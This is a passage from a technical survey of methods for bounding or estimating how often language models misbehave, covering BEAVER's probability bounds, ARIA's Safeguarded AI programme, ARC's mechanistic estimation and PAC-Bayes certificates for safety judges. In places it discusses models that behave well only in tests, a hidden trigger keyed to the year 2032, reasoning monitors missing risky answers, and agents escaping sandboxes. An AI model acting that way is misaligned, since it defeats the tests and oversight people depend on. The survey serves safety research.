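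All possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a token, with the probability that the model assigns it at that point, and each complete path is a response. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that exact response. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give the exact elicitation probability, but the number of paths grows exponentially with response length.

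Part of the tree is enough for a bound. Suppose the assistant answers a prompt after its search has timed out. A program explores the tree and finds honest responses with a total probability of 70% and responses that falsely claim a search with a total of 10%. It has not explored the remaining 20%. The chance of a false claim is at least 10%, because the responses already found contribute that much. It is at most 30%, because the worst case is that every unexplored response contains a false claim. In general,

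lower bound on harm = probability of responses found to be harmful

upper bound on harm = lower bound + probability of everything unresolved

Further exploration can only raise the first number and lower the second. A user can therefore stop at any point and still have valid bounds, which hold without a confidence level. The program can give an upper bound only if it also accounts for harmless responses, because these reduce the unresolved part.

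BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch of the tree. Each step takes one forward pass, a single run of the network that gives the probabilities for the next token. The user sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops once every unresolved branch has a probability of at most ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per forward pass can meet this condition in fewer passes.

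The work is finite because the probabilities of all branches of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. But many tiny branches can together account for most of the probability. If a model gives each token it picks a probability of 90%, the chance of a particular response is about 3% at 32 tokens and about 1 in 10^23 at 500 tokens. For responses of ordinary length, the program would stop with nearly all the probability unresolved and an upper bound close to 100%.

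### What the bounds show for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They capped responses at 16 tokens when testing for leaks of private email addresses and at 32 when testing for insecure code and toxic text. Every prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often the models behave badly in ordinary use.

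The table gives bounds on the chance of a toxic response, averaged over prompts and converted from bounds on the chance of a safe one. The last column sorts the prompts by whether the program proved that the chance of a toxic response was above 10% (risky), proved that it was at most 10% (safe), or could not decide.

| Model | BEAVER's bounds | Bounds from random responses | Risky / safe / undecided |
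|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9–32% | 0.3–35% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21–43% | 0.4–45% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61–99.6% | 2–99.8% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68–97% | 5–98% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76–98% | 3–99% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The third column comes from a baseline that draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as this baseline did, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. On insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky and left 40 to 54% of prompts undecided, depending on the model.

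An ordinary confidence interval is a stronger baseline. On toxic text, BEAVER used an average of 595 forward passes per prompt for Gemma and left a gap of 29 percentage points between its bounds. The same number of passes could generate about 18 responses of 32 tokens. If 15 of them were toxic, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would be 38 points wide. BEAVER's gap is narrower for the same number of passes, and its bounds are certain. But with the full 2,500 passes allowed, sampling would give an interval about 19 points wide, and its width depends on the number of responses, whatever their length.

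The settings also limit how low an upper bound can go. To save memory, the program keeps only the most probable tokens that together cover 99% of the probability at each step and counts the rest as unresolved. This can leave up to 1% unresolved at the first token alone. A guarantee of at most 10 false claims in 100,000 turns would require the total unresolved probability to be below 0.01%. A user could keep more tokens, but this would take more memory.

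To extend the results from single prompts to a distribution, the team sampled prompts from it and applied a Clopper-Pearson interval to the number proved risky. In the email task, a prompt is risky if the model leaks an address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in this task are risky for each of the five models. This is strong evidence of a problem, but a buyer who wants assurance needs an upper bound on the share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the 142 prompts proved safe imply that at most about 58% are risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, with one safe prompt in 300, the upper bound is close to 100% and therefore useless.

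Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so a proof cannot cover the full tree of possible outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains and applied the proof only to the answer after each one. When the chain contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

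The bounds apply to one set of weights at a temperature of 1, the setting that uses the model's token probabilities unchanged. Computing them requires access to those probabilities, which developers have but most customers don't. The grader must also always give the same response the same verdict. The grader's mistakes distort a proved bound as much as they distort a test result.

### Lower bounds on very rare responses

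Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree to prove that a model can give a harmful response even when such responses are too rare for sampling to find. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless example responses to get a direction associated with harm. Their program explores branches that are probable and close to that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search takes longer to find harmful responses, but each one it finds still adds its exact probability to the lower bound.

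Using 1,000 tokens, the method proved a harm probability of at least 1.3 in a million for one request to Llama 3.2 3B. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound about 10%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere between one in a million and one in ten. For Phi-4, the proved bounds were at most 3 in 100 trillion, too small to matter in practice at any volume of traffic.

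Such a result can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain response, and the responses found can serve as training data to correct the behaviour. But it can't support a guarantee, because the lower bound can also be near zero when the search has missed such responses. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran a version of this method with BEAVER's budget, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did and didn't prove any safe.

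### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Exploring a network's outputs does not use any knowledge of how the network works. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by using that knowledge. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

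The longest proof runs the network on every list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, which is few enough to check, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof can show that the network always gives more weight to larger numbers, then put an upper limit on how much everything else could interfere. Shorter proofs usually gave looser bounds, but the bounds were tighter when the proof used a more accurate account of how the network works. The main obstacle was many small errors with no apparent pattern. These probably mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up in the same direction. Researchers can instead assume that such errors cancel, but this gives them an estimate rather than a proof.

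### World model, specification and verifier

A bound on the wording of a reply does not limit the effects of an agent's actions. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a research programme for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aims at proofs about those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues published the general idea the same year under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

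In the programme's design, AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Developers adapt a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. Another AI then searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below a limit. A small program, itself proved correct, checks the proof before the controller may operate. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

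One kind of proof uses a certificate, a function that gives every state of the world a score. Take a controller for a power grid, and suppose three things hold in the world model:

1. Scores are never negative, and every unsafe state has a score of at least 1.
2. The score never rises on average from one step to the next, whatever state the grid is in.
3. The starting state has a score of 0.001.

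Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the controller runs. Long tasks are hard to test because small risks at each step add up, and this bound avoids that problem. An AI can search for the function by trial and error. The verifier only has to check the three conditions, although the second must hold for every state.

This division of labour is the best argument for the approach, because nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. A correct checker rejects any false proof. A proof over all states in the world model also covers both tests and real use, so it holds even if the controller can tell them apart. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) adds that proofs should be harder to cheat on than ordinary software tests, since the code has to work in every case, not just the tested ones.

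Dalrymple also argues that companies would adopt such systems if they performed better than existing ones. ARIA (2024) gives the example of balancing Britain's power grid, which cost £7 billion over 2022/3. A certified controller that cut this cost by 1% would save £70 million a year.

### Can anyone write down harm, or the world?

Critics doubt that a formula can capture harm. A specification for a power grid can set limits on voltage and frequency, but one for a general assistant would have to cover fraud, bad medical advice and false claims about searches, in any language. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose own proofs depend on a grader, accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Dalrymple's reply is to build tools that let experts write specifications for one application at a time. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, suggests limiting the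 probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. A grid controller would then not be held responsible for outages that a storm would have caused anyway, but someone would still have to list the harmful outcomes.

The world model is a harder problem, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model can still fail in practice. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in 1993. Dalrymple proposes proofs that hold for a whole family of possible conditions, so the model has to include the true conditions but doesn't have to identify them. Ammann adds monitoring during use, which would compare observations with the model and could switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Both ideas seem workable for a grid, where engineers know the physics well. They would help much less with an assistant that talks to millions of people,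 because the world model would have to predict what those people do with the assistant's answers.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would use many world models at once to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks any plausible reading of the safety rules, and would block the action if the probability is too high.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows what such a bound requires. Suppose the system holds a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If the true theory is on the list with starting probability π, then with confidence 1 - δ its probability never falls below δπ. The true theory's prediction of harm makes up at least that share of the average prediction, so

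true chance of harm ≤ average predicted chance of harm / (δπ)

If π is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, the divisor is 1/20,000. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of harm, the guardrail would have to block every action whose average predicted chance of harm is above 1 in 2 million, probably including many harmless ones. The bound also assumes exact calculation over a list that includes the truth. A trained neural network would only approximate that calculation, and the bound does not cover the resulting error.

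### Cost, and a change of course at ARIA

Proofs have always been laborious. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers spent roughly 20 person-years verifying it. Ammann acknowledges that the effort has grown steeply with system size, and bets that AI will reduce it. Even so, nobody can currently use these methods to give strong assurances about what a frontier model will do.

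ARIA's programme had set aside £18 million for machine-learning work meant to produce verifiable controllers, but in November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team for that work. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead. Dalrymple said he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

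*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, reports that the agency has also dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. By December 2026 it was putting £22 million of a £59 million budget into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. First-phase projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end. One first-phase team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

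ARIA made these decisions mainly because AI was advancing faster than expected, so they don't refute the original idea. But the programme now seems unlikely to show that a certified AI controller can beat existing methods in a real operation, which was the most important test.

### Proofs about the software around a model

Ordinary software is much better suited to proof than a language model, because its programmers wrote it to a plan, its rules are explicit, and engineers can often state exactly what it must never do. In HACMS, an American defence research programme, formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

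Suppose an agent can delete files only through a small program that first checks for a person's approval. Engineers could try to prove that no sequence of requests makes the program delete anything without approval. Unlike any test of the agent itself, the proof would cover every possible sequence of requests, so it would still hold if the developer replaced the model, users attacked it, or the agent behaved well only in tests.

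The assumptions then concern the program's surroundings. The agent must have no other way to delete files, the hardware must work as described, and the approval must come from a person who understands the request. A proof that the sandbox in OpenAI's July 2026 hacking tests blocked all unauthorised connections would have had to cover every service the agents could reach, because one flawed service outside the proof could have let them escape.

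The method also works only for harms that the program can recognise. A program can block every deletion request because these requests have a fixed form, but no exact rule identifies false claims in plain English.

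## Predicting behaviour from a network's weights

A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's outputs by calculating from its weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. Unlike a proof, it assumes that most of the small errors inside the network cancel. It can therefore estimate the probability of events that no test has produced, but the estimate can be wrong.

### A calculation in place of a million samples

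Suppose a neuron receives an input x from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. It outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called a ReLU. The formula for the bell curve gives the neuron's average output directly:

average output = s / √(2π), or about 0.4s

Someone who estimated this average by sampling would need about 21,000 samples for a typical error of 1%.

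The calculation helps even more with rare events. Under the same bell curve, x exceeds 5s about 3 times in 10 million, so a million samples would have a 75% chance of containing no such case.

In a real network, each layer's outputs feed the next layer, and these outputs are no longer normally distributed. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive independent normal inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a third neuron applies a ReLU to the difference between their outputs. The difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.33 for the third neuron, but the true average is 0.28. The estimate is 17% too high because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a normal variable. This error usually shrinks when hundreds of neurons feed the next one, since a sum of many small independent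 terms is close to normal.

The error is worse if the first two neurons receive the same input. Their difference is then always zero, but an estimate that treats them as independent still gives 0.33. Interval arithmetic fails in a similar way. A good estimate has to account for which neurons vary together.

### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on such estimates since at least 2022, when it published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason for them to be related. Filan (2023), who interviewed a co-author of the paper, says an early aim of the work was to define "mechanistic anomalies", strange events inside a network that might be signs of bad behaviour. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output better than sampling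 can.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how much sampling the presumption of independence could avoid. Suppose a reply is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10^18. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is a trillion times too low.

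A mechanistic method may run the network on a few inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to other inputs. In another of ARC's examples, a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. If the network has 2^n possible inputs, a mechanistic method would estimate 100/2^n, because it would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest.

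That answer seems unreasonable if the network does always output 1. ARC believes that there is then a short explanation of why it does, and that the method should have to use that explanation. This requirement matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would also pass a hundred tests in a row.

Mathematicians reason in this way about whole numbers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. The natural guess, which treats each number as unrelated to the others, is half. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 have an even count, sampling would give an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate would rise from 50% by only about two millionths of a percentage point, because it would still assume that half of the unchecked numbers have an even count. Nobody has proved that the numbers behave independently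 in the required sense. If they don't, ARC expects that there is a reason and that adding it to the calculation would correct the estimate.

### Passing cumulants through the layers

ARC's main method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

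The user chooses the highest order to track, K. The method then works in four steps:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. Each neuron receives a weighted sum, so the new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones.
3. Apply the ReLU. The method replaces it with a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's input usually falls, calculates the new cumulants from that, and drops terms that should be small.
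4. Repeat for every layer, then report the average of the output.

For two different neurons i and j, the main term in step 3 is

new covariance ≈ c_i × c_j × old covariance

where c_i is the chance that neuron i receives a positive input. If both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The exact answer is 0.0258, so the formula is about 3% too low.

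The same formula underestimates a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself), giving 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, and the terms the formula drops are even smaller. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the error in it does not shrink either.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle variances and similar quantities separately. When K is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed these two corrections, the method's error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

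### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues at ARC tested the method on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random and used normally distributed noise as input. They ran each network on about 17 billion samples to find the true averages.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some of the four-layer cases, they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling.

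The paper also proves that, at any fixed depth, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, if the target error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activations, which exclude ReLU, though the team expects it to extend to other activation functions. It concerns the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network.

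Depth is the main weakness. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

(L/n)^K

With K = 4, doubling the depth would raise this limit sixteenfold but leave the sampling error unchanged. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

The savings are also counted in arithmetic operations, and the team excluded redundant operations that its program performs but a better one could skip. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling. Most of the delay comes from steps that account for a small share of the arithmetic, and the team expects better programming to fix it.

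For behavioural guarantees, the test on rare events matters most. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of an unusually high value. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, where sampling has a typical error of ten times the true value, much worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative the team tried until the probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

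An error of 30% would be small enough for many guarantees. By comparison, forecasts of the worst prompt made from a few hundred tests of Claude models were typically off by a factor of 47, although that problem was much harder. But the 30% figure describes a group of networks, and the error for any one of them could be larger. Turning an estimate into an upper bound would require knowing how often these larger errors occur.

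The larger gap is that these networks are random and untrained. Unlike language models, they have no attention mechanism, don't generate text token by token, and take noise instead of prompts as input. Hilton (2025) acknowledges in *Low probability estimation* that when ARC researchers tried a simpler method on the last layer of small transformers, importance sampling did better.

In June 2026, ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its method for random networks with eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works better. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

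### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling for every kind of network, a claim it calls the matching sampling principle. In its first wording, the principle held that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, that makes a good estimate possible. Using the explanation and no more computation than 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator should achieve

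(estimate - true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples and take about the same time.

This wording has a loophole, because the explanation can contain the answer. "The assistant makes false tool claims in 0.01% of turns" would be short, accurate and quick to use, but it would explain nothing about the network. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, the context. The explanation must be fixed before the contexts are drawn, and the estimator must then do as well as sampling, averaged over random contexts. In the tool example, the context could be the system prompt. Even 100 bits of context allow about 10^30 possibilities, so no explanation of the permitted length could list an answer for each.

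An explanation may exist but be impossible to find. A third version, which ARC calls "train and explain", therefore requires a procedure that follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

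The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because on some networks it cannot do much better. For example, if a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random results, an estimator with time to check half of them will do only slightly better than a sampler. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. But the principle is still a conjecture, and it can't yet be proved as stated because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

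### Advice for trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can change that. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, independently of each other, and training produces a third that is active only when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three look unrelated, so the relationship doesn't show up in the averages and covariances. An estimate with K = 2 would put the chance that all three are active at 1 in 8, but this never happens. A network could contain millions of such relationships, among much larger groups of neurons, and tracking all the possible ones would take far too much computation.

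ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order relationships matter, and compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is the random network at the start of training, where the method already works if the network is wide enough. The inductive step would update the advice each time training changes the weights.

The advice could describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the network as a typical product of that process, much as it now treats a random network as a typical draw from a bell curve. ARC does not think this works quite as stated. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

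The plan to watch training is also meant to address a possible obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but an observer who had recorded how each structure formed might still be able to explain it.

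Researchers have made some progress on trained networks, but only on tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC tried to calculate the accuracy of three of them from their weights.

| Weights | Numbers in list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
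| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

Given two numbers, x0 and x1, the smallest network has to output which is smaller. It checks whether a0·x0 - a1·x1 is positive, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. When x0 and x1 are nearly equal, a0 and a1 agree to about 1 part in 2,048. On a plane where each point is a pair (x0, x1), the network makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside the line x0 = x1. Together these span about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π in a full circle, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

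This approach requires examining each region of the plane separately, and in deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. In the 432-weight network, they identified what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, approximately records the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to analyse in the same way, and the approximation errors build up. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

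### Christiano's assessment

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano explains why he came back to lead the organisation and uses GPT-5.6 to show how far the field has to go. Anyone with access to the model can test it on randomly generated simple maths problems and measure how often it solves them. Nobody can calculate that success rate from the model's workings, and Christiano sees no prospect of doing so soon.

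ARC's programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gives less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, then using those explanations to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

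A good estimator would help most with models that behave well only in tests. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger this in a test, testers would have to forge convincing news from 2032. With the estimator, they could instead randomise details such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the forgeries might be convincing. If three neurons each detect one detail and the model misbehaves when all three are active, the estimator could calculate the chance of that even if it never happened in testing. Testers would still have to randomise the right details, because otherwise the trigger might have no chance of appearing.

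### Can explanations keep up with training?

Finding an explanation for a network's behaviour might take far more resources than training the network. Christiano responds by pointing to the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and also explained them by hand. Developers now find much more complex behaviours by gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's weights in training, and he hopes that the same process can find the explanations too.

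The evidence from trained networks does not yet support this hope. Training a network with 432 weights takes very little computation, but researchers have not managed to explain one despite substantial effort. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they worked largely by hand, while ARC wants an automatic method. But no such method exists, and Christiano acknowledges that ARC cannot yet produce the exhaustive explanations it wants for even the simplest networks. One reader replied that he had calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but he keeps the code private.

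### Inputs without a formula

The tests on random networks used inputs with a known formula. No formula describes what people will ask an assistant, and we can't derive one from the network's weights. Suppose the assistant makes a false tool claim only when a prompt has three features, each of which appears in 1 prompt in 1,000. If the features are independent, the rate is 1 in a billion. If they always appear together, it is 1 in 1,000. Even a perfect explanation of the network wouldn't show which rate is correct, because that depends on what users ask.

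In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC proposes using samples to learn about the inputs and mechanistic methods to analyse the model. Training has optimised the model to look good to its developers and may have taught it to deceive them, but users' questions have not been optimised this way. Generalising from a sample of questions should therefore be safer than generalising from a sample of the model's answers.

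In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. The estimator uses T sampled inputs to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from the resulting curve. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as with ordinary sampling, but is smaller for the same T. This assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. Conversations don't follow such a simple distribution, and ARC has spent very little time on the problem. For an agent that searches the web, the estimator would also have to predict what the agent finds there.

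The estimator also needs an exact rule for what counts as harm. ARC proposes using another AI system as the grader and analysing the model and grader together, so the estimator would need an explanation of both. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that an incident would look terrible if someone investigated it. This avoids defining every harm in advance, but the estimate would miss any harm a model could hide from investigators.

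## Predicting what training will do to behaviour

A test result or a mechanistic estimate describes one checkpoint, the saved state of a model at one moment in its training. Developers usually go on to train the model for longer, correct faults that users report, and let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each step changes the weights, and a change aimed at one behaviour can alter others. If a developer trains the assistant from the tool example to write better code, the old test results don't establish an upper limit on how often the new version will falsely claim to have run a search.

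### What a guarantee across training would cover

A guarantee across training would limit the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. For example, a developer might claim that fine-tuning version 3 on a given dataset, with a given objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and for at most 1,000 steps, will produce a model that falsely claims to have run a tool in at most 20 of 100,000 turns of ordinary chat. The confidence level would have to allow for chance in training, because examples arrive in random order and two runs on the same data can produce different models.

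Developers can retest every checkpoint instead of predicting how training will change a model's behaviour. But they can't retest an open-weight model that a customer has fine-tuned privately, and a sufficiently capable model could do damage before its tests are finished.

Good behaviour before fine-tuning does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different pre-training data, some of which initially misbehaved much less than others. After fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, all four became broadly misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers.

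### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest kind depends on how briefly someone can describe the model. With probability at least 1 - β,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (k ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2n) ]

Here n is the number of independent training examples, β is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and k is the number of bits in the model's description, using a code chosen before anyone saw the data. There are at most 2^k descriptions of k bits, so if k is small compared with n, it is unlikely that any of these models fits the examples by luck. A model that has memorised its data needs a long description, which makes the bound loose.

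PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The developer fixes one distribution, P, before seeing the data, and chooses another, Q, after training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from P. One standard form is

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/β) ] / n

where both errors are averages over Q, and the lower-case kl is the same divergence applied to two error rates. If Q consists of a single model and P favours models with short descriptions, KL(Q‖P) is at most about k ln 2. The result is a compression bound like the first one.

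For large networks, these formulas usually give an error limit of 100% or more, which is called vacuous because it rules nothing out. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first non-vacuous limits for language models, the largest of which had over 800 million weights. The method compressed the models so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). The later paper counts tokens instead of whole documents as data points and obtains limits for models with up to 70 billion weights.

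These bounds limit the average error in predicting the next token on text from the same source as the training text. They do not limit a model's conduct, and researchers compute them before post-training, which changes the weights again.

### Bounds for the models that judge other models

Bounds on a narrower task are closer to practical use. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing safety models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of labelled examples.

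LoRA fine-tuning freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. In its standard form, it gave vacuous bounds every time. Even these small matrices took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe on the largest dataset. Lamb and colleagues therefore used a much more restricted addition and stored its numbers very coarsely, and in one case it took only 80 bits to describe. The original model does not count towards this length, provided that it does not depend on the examples used for the certificate.

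The table uses the simple formula above, with 95% confidence and a few extra bits to mark where the description ends.

| Size of the trained addition | Labelled examples | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 792 | 20 percentage points |
| 80 bits | 300,567 | 1 percentage point |
| 800,000 bits | 300,567 | 96 percentage points |

Lamb and colleagues could use their tighter formula to certify that the most compact judges were wrong on at most 16.9 to 22.6% of cases in the largest dataset, depending on the model. But those judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges trained with standard LoRA.

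A developer could also bound the finished judge's error by testing it on examples kept out of training. The PAC-Bayes method uses the same examples for both training and certification, which is useful when there are only 792 of them. But an error bound of 17% is far too high for counting behaviour as rare as the false tool claims.

The certificate is also valid only while the monitored model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of prompts stay the same, so it lapses when the developer releases a new checkpoint of the assistant.

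### Scaling laws predict the average

Scaling laws are the most successful forecasts in machine learning. They predict a model's loss, which is the average of -log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of this kind made shortly after GPT-4's training run began. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and it was accurate.

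Loss is predictable partly because it averages over everything, but this also makes it nearly useless for predicting rare behaviours. Suppose 10 of 100,000 training replies contain a false tool claim, and each reply has 500 tokens. A model that made such claims in 1 of 100 replies, a hundred times too often, would have a loss per token only about 0.00002 higher than a model with the right rate. Typical loss is around 2, so this difference would be too small to detect with any scaling law.

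Forecasts of results on particular tasks are much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

### Two theories of what training finds

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Singular learning theory, which grew out of the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, tries to explain which of them learning will favour. It gives each solution a score of approximately

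n × loss + λ log n

The local learning coefficient, λ, is low when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. In Bayesian learning, a solution becomes exponentially more probable as its score falls.

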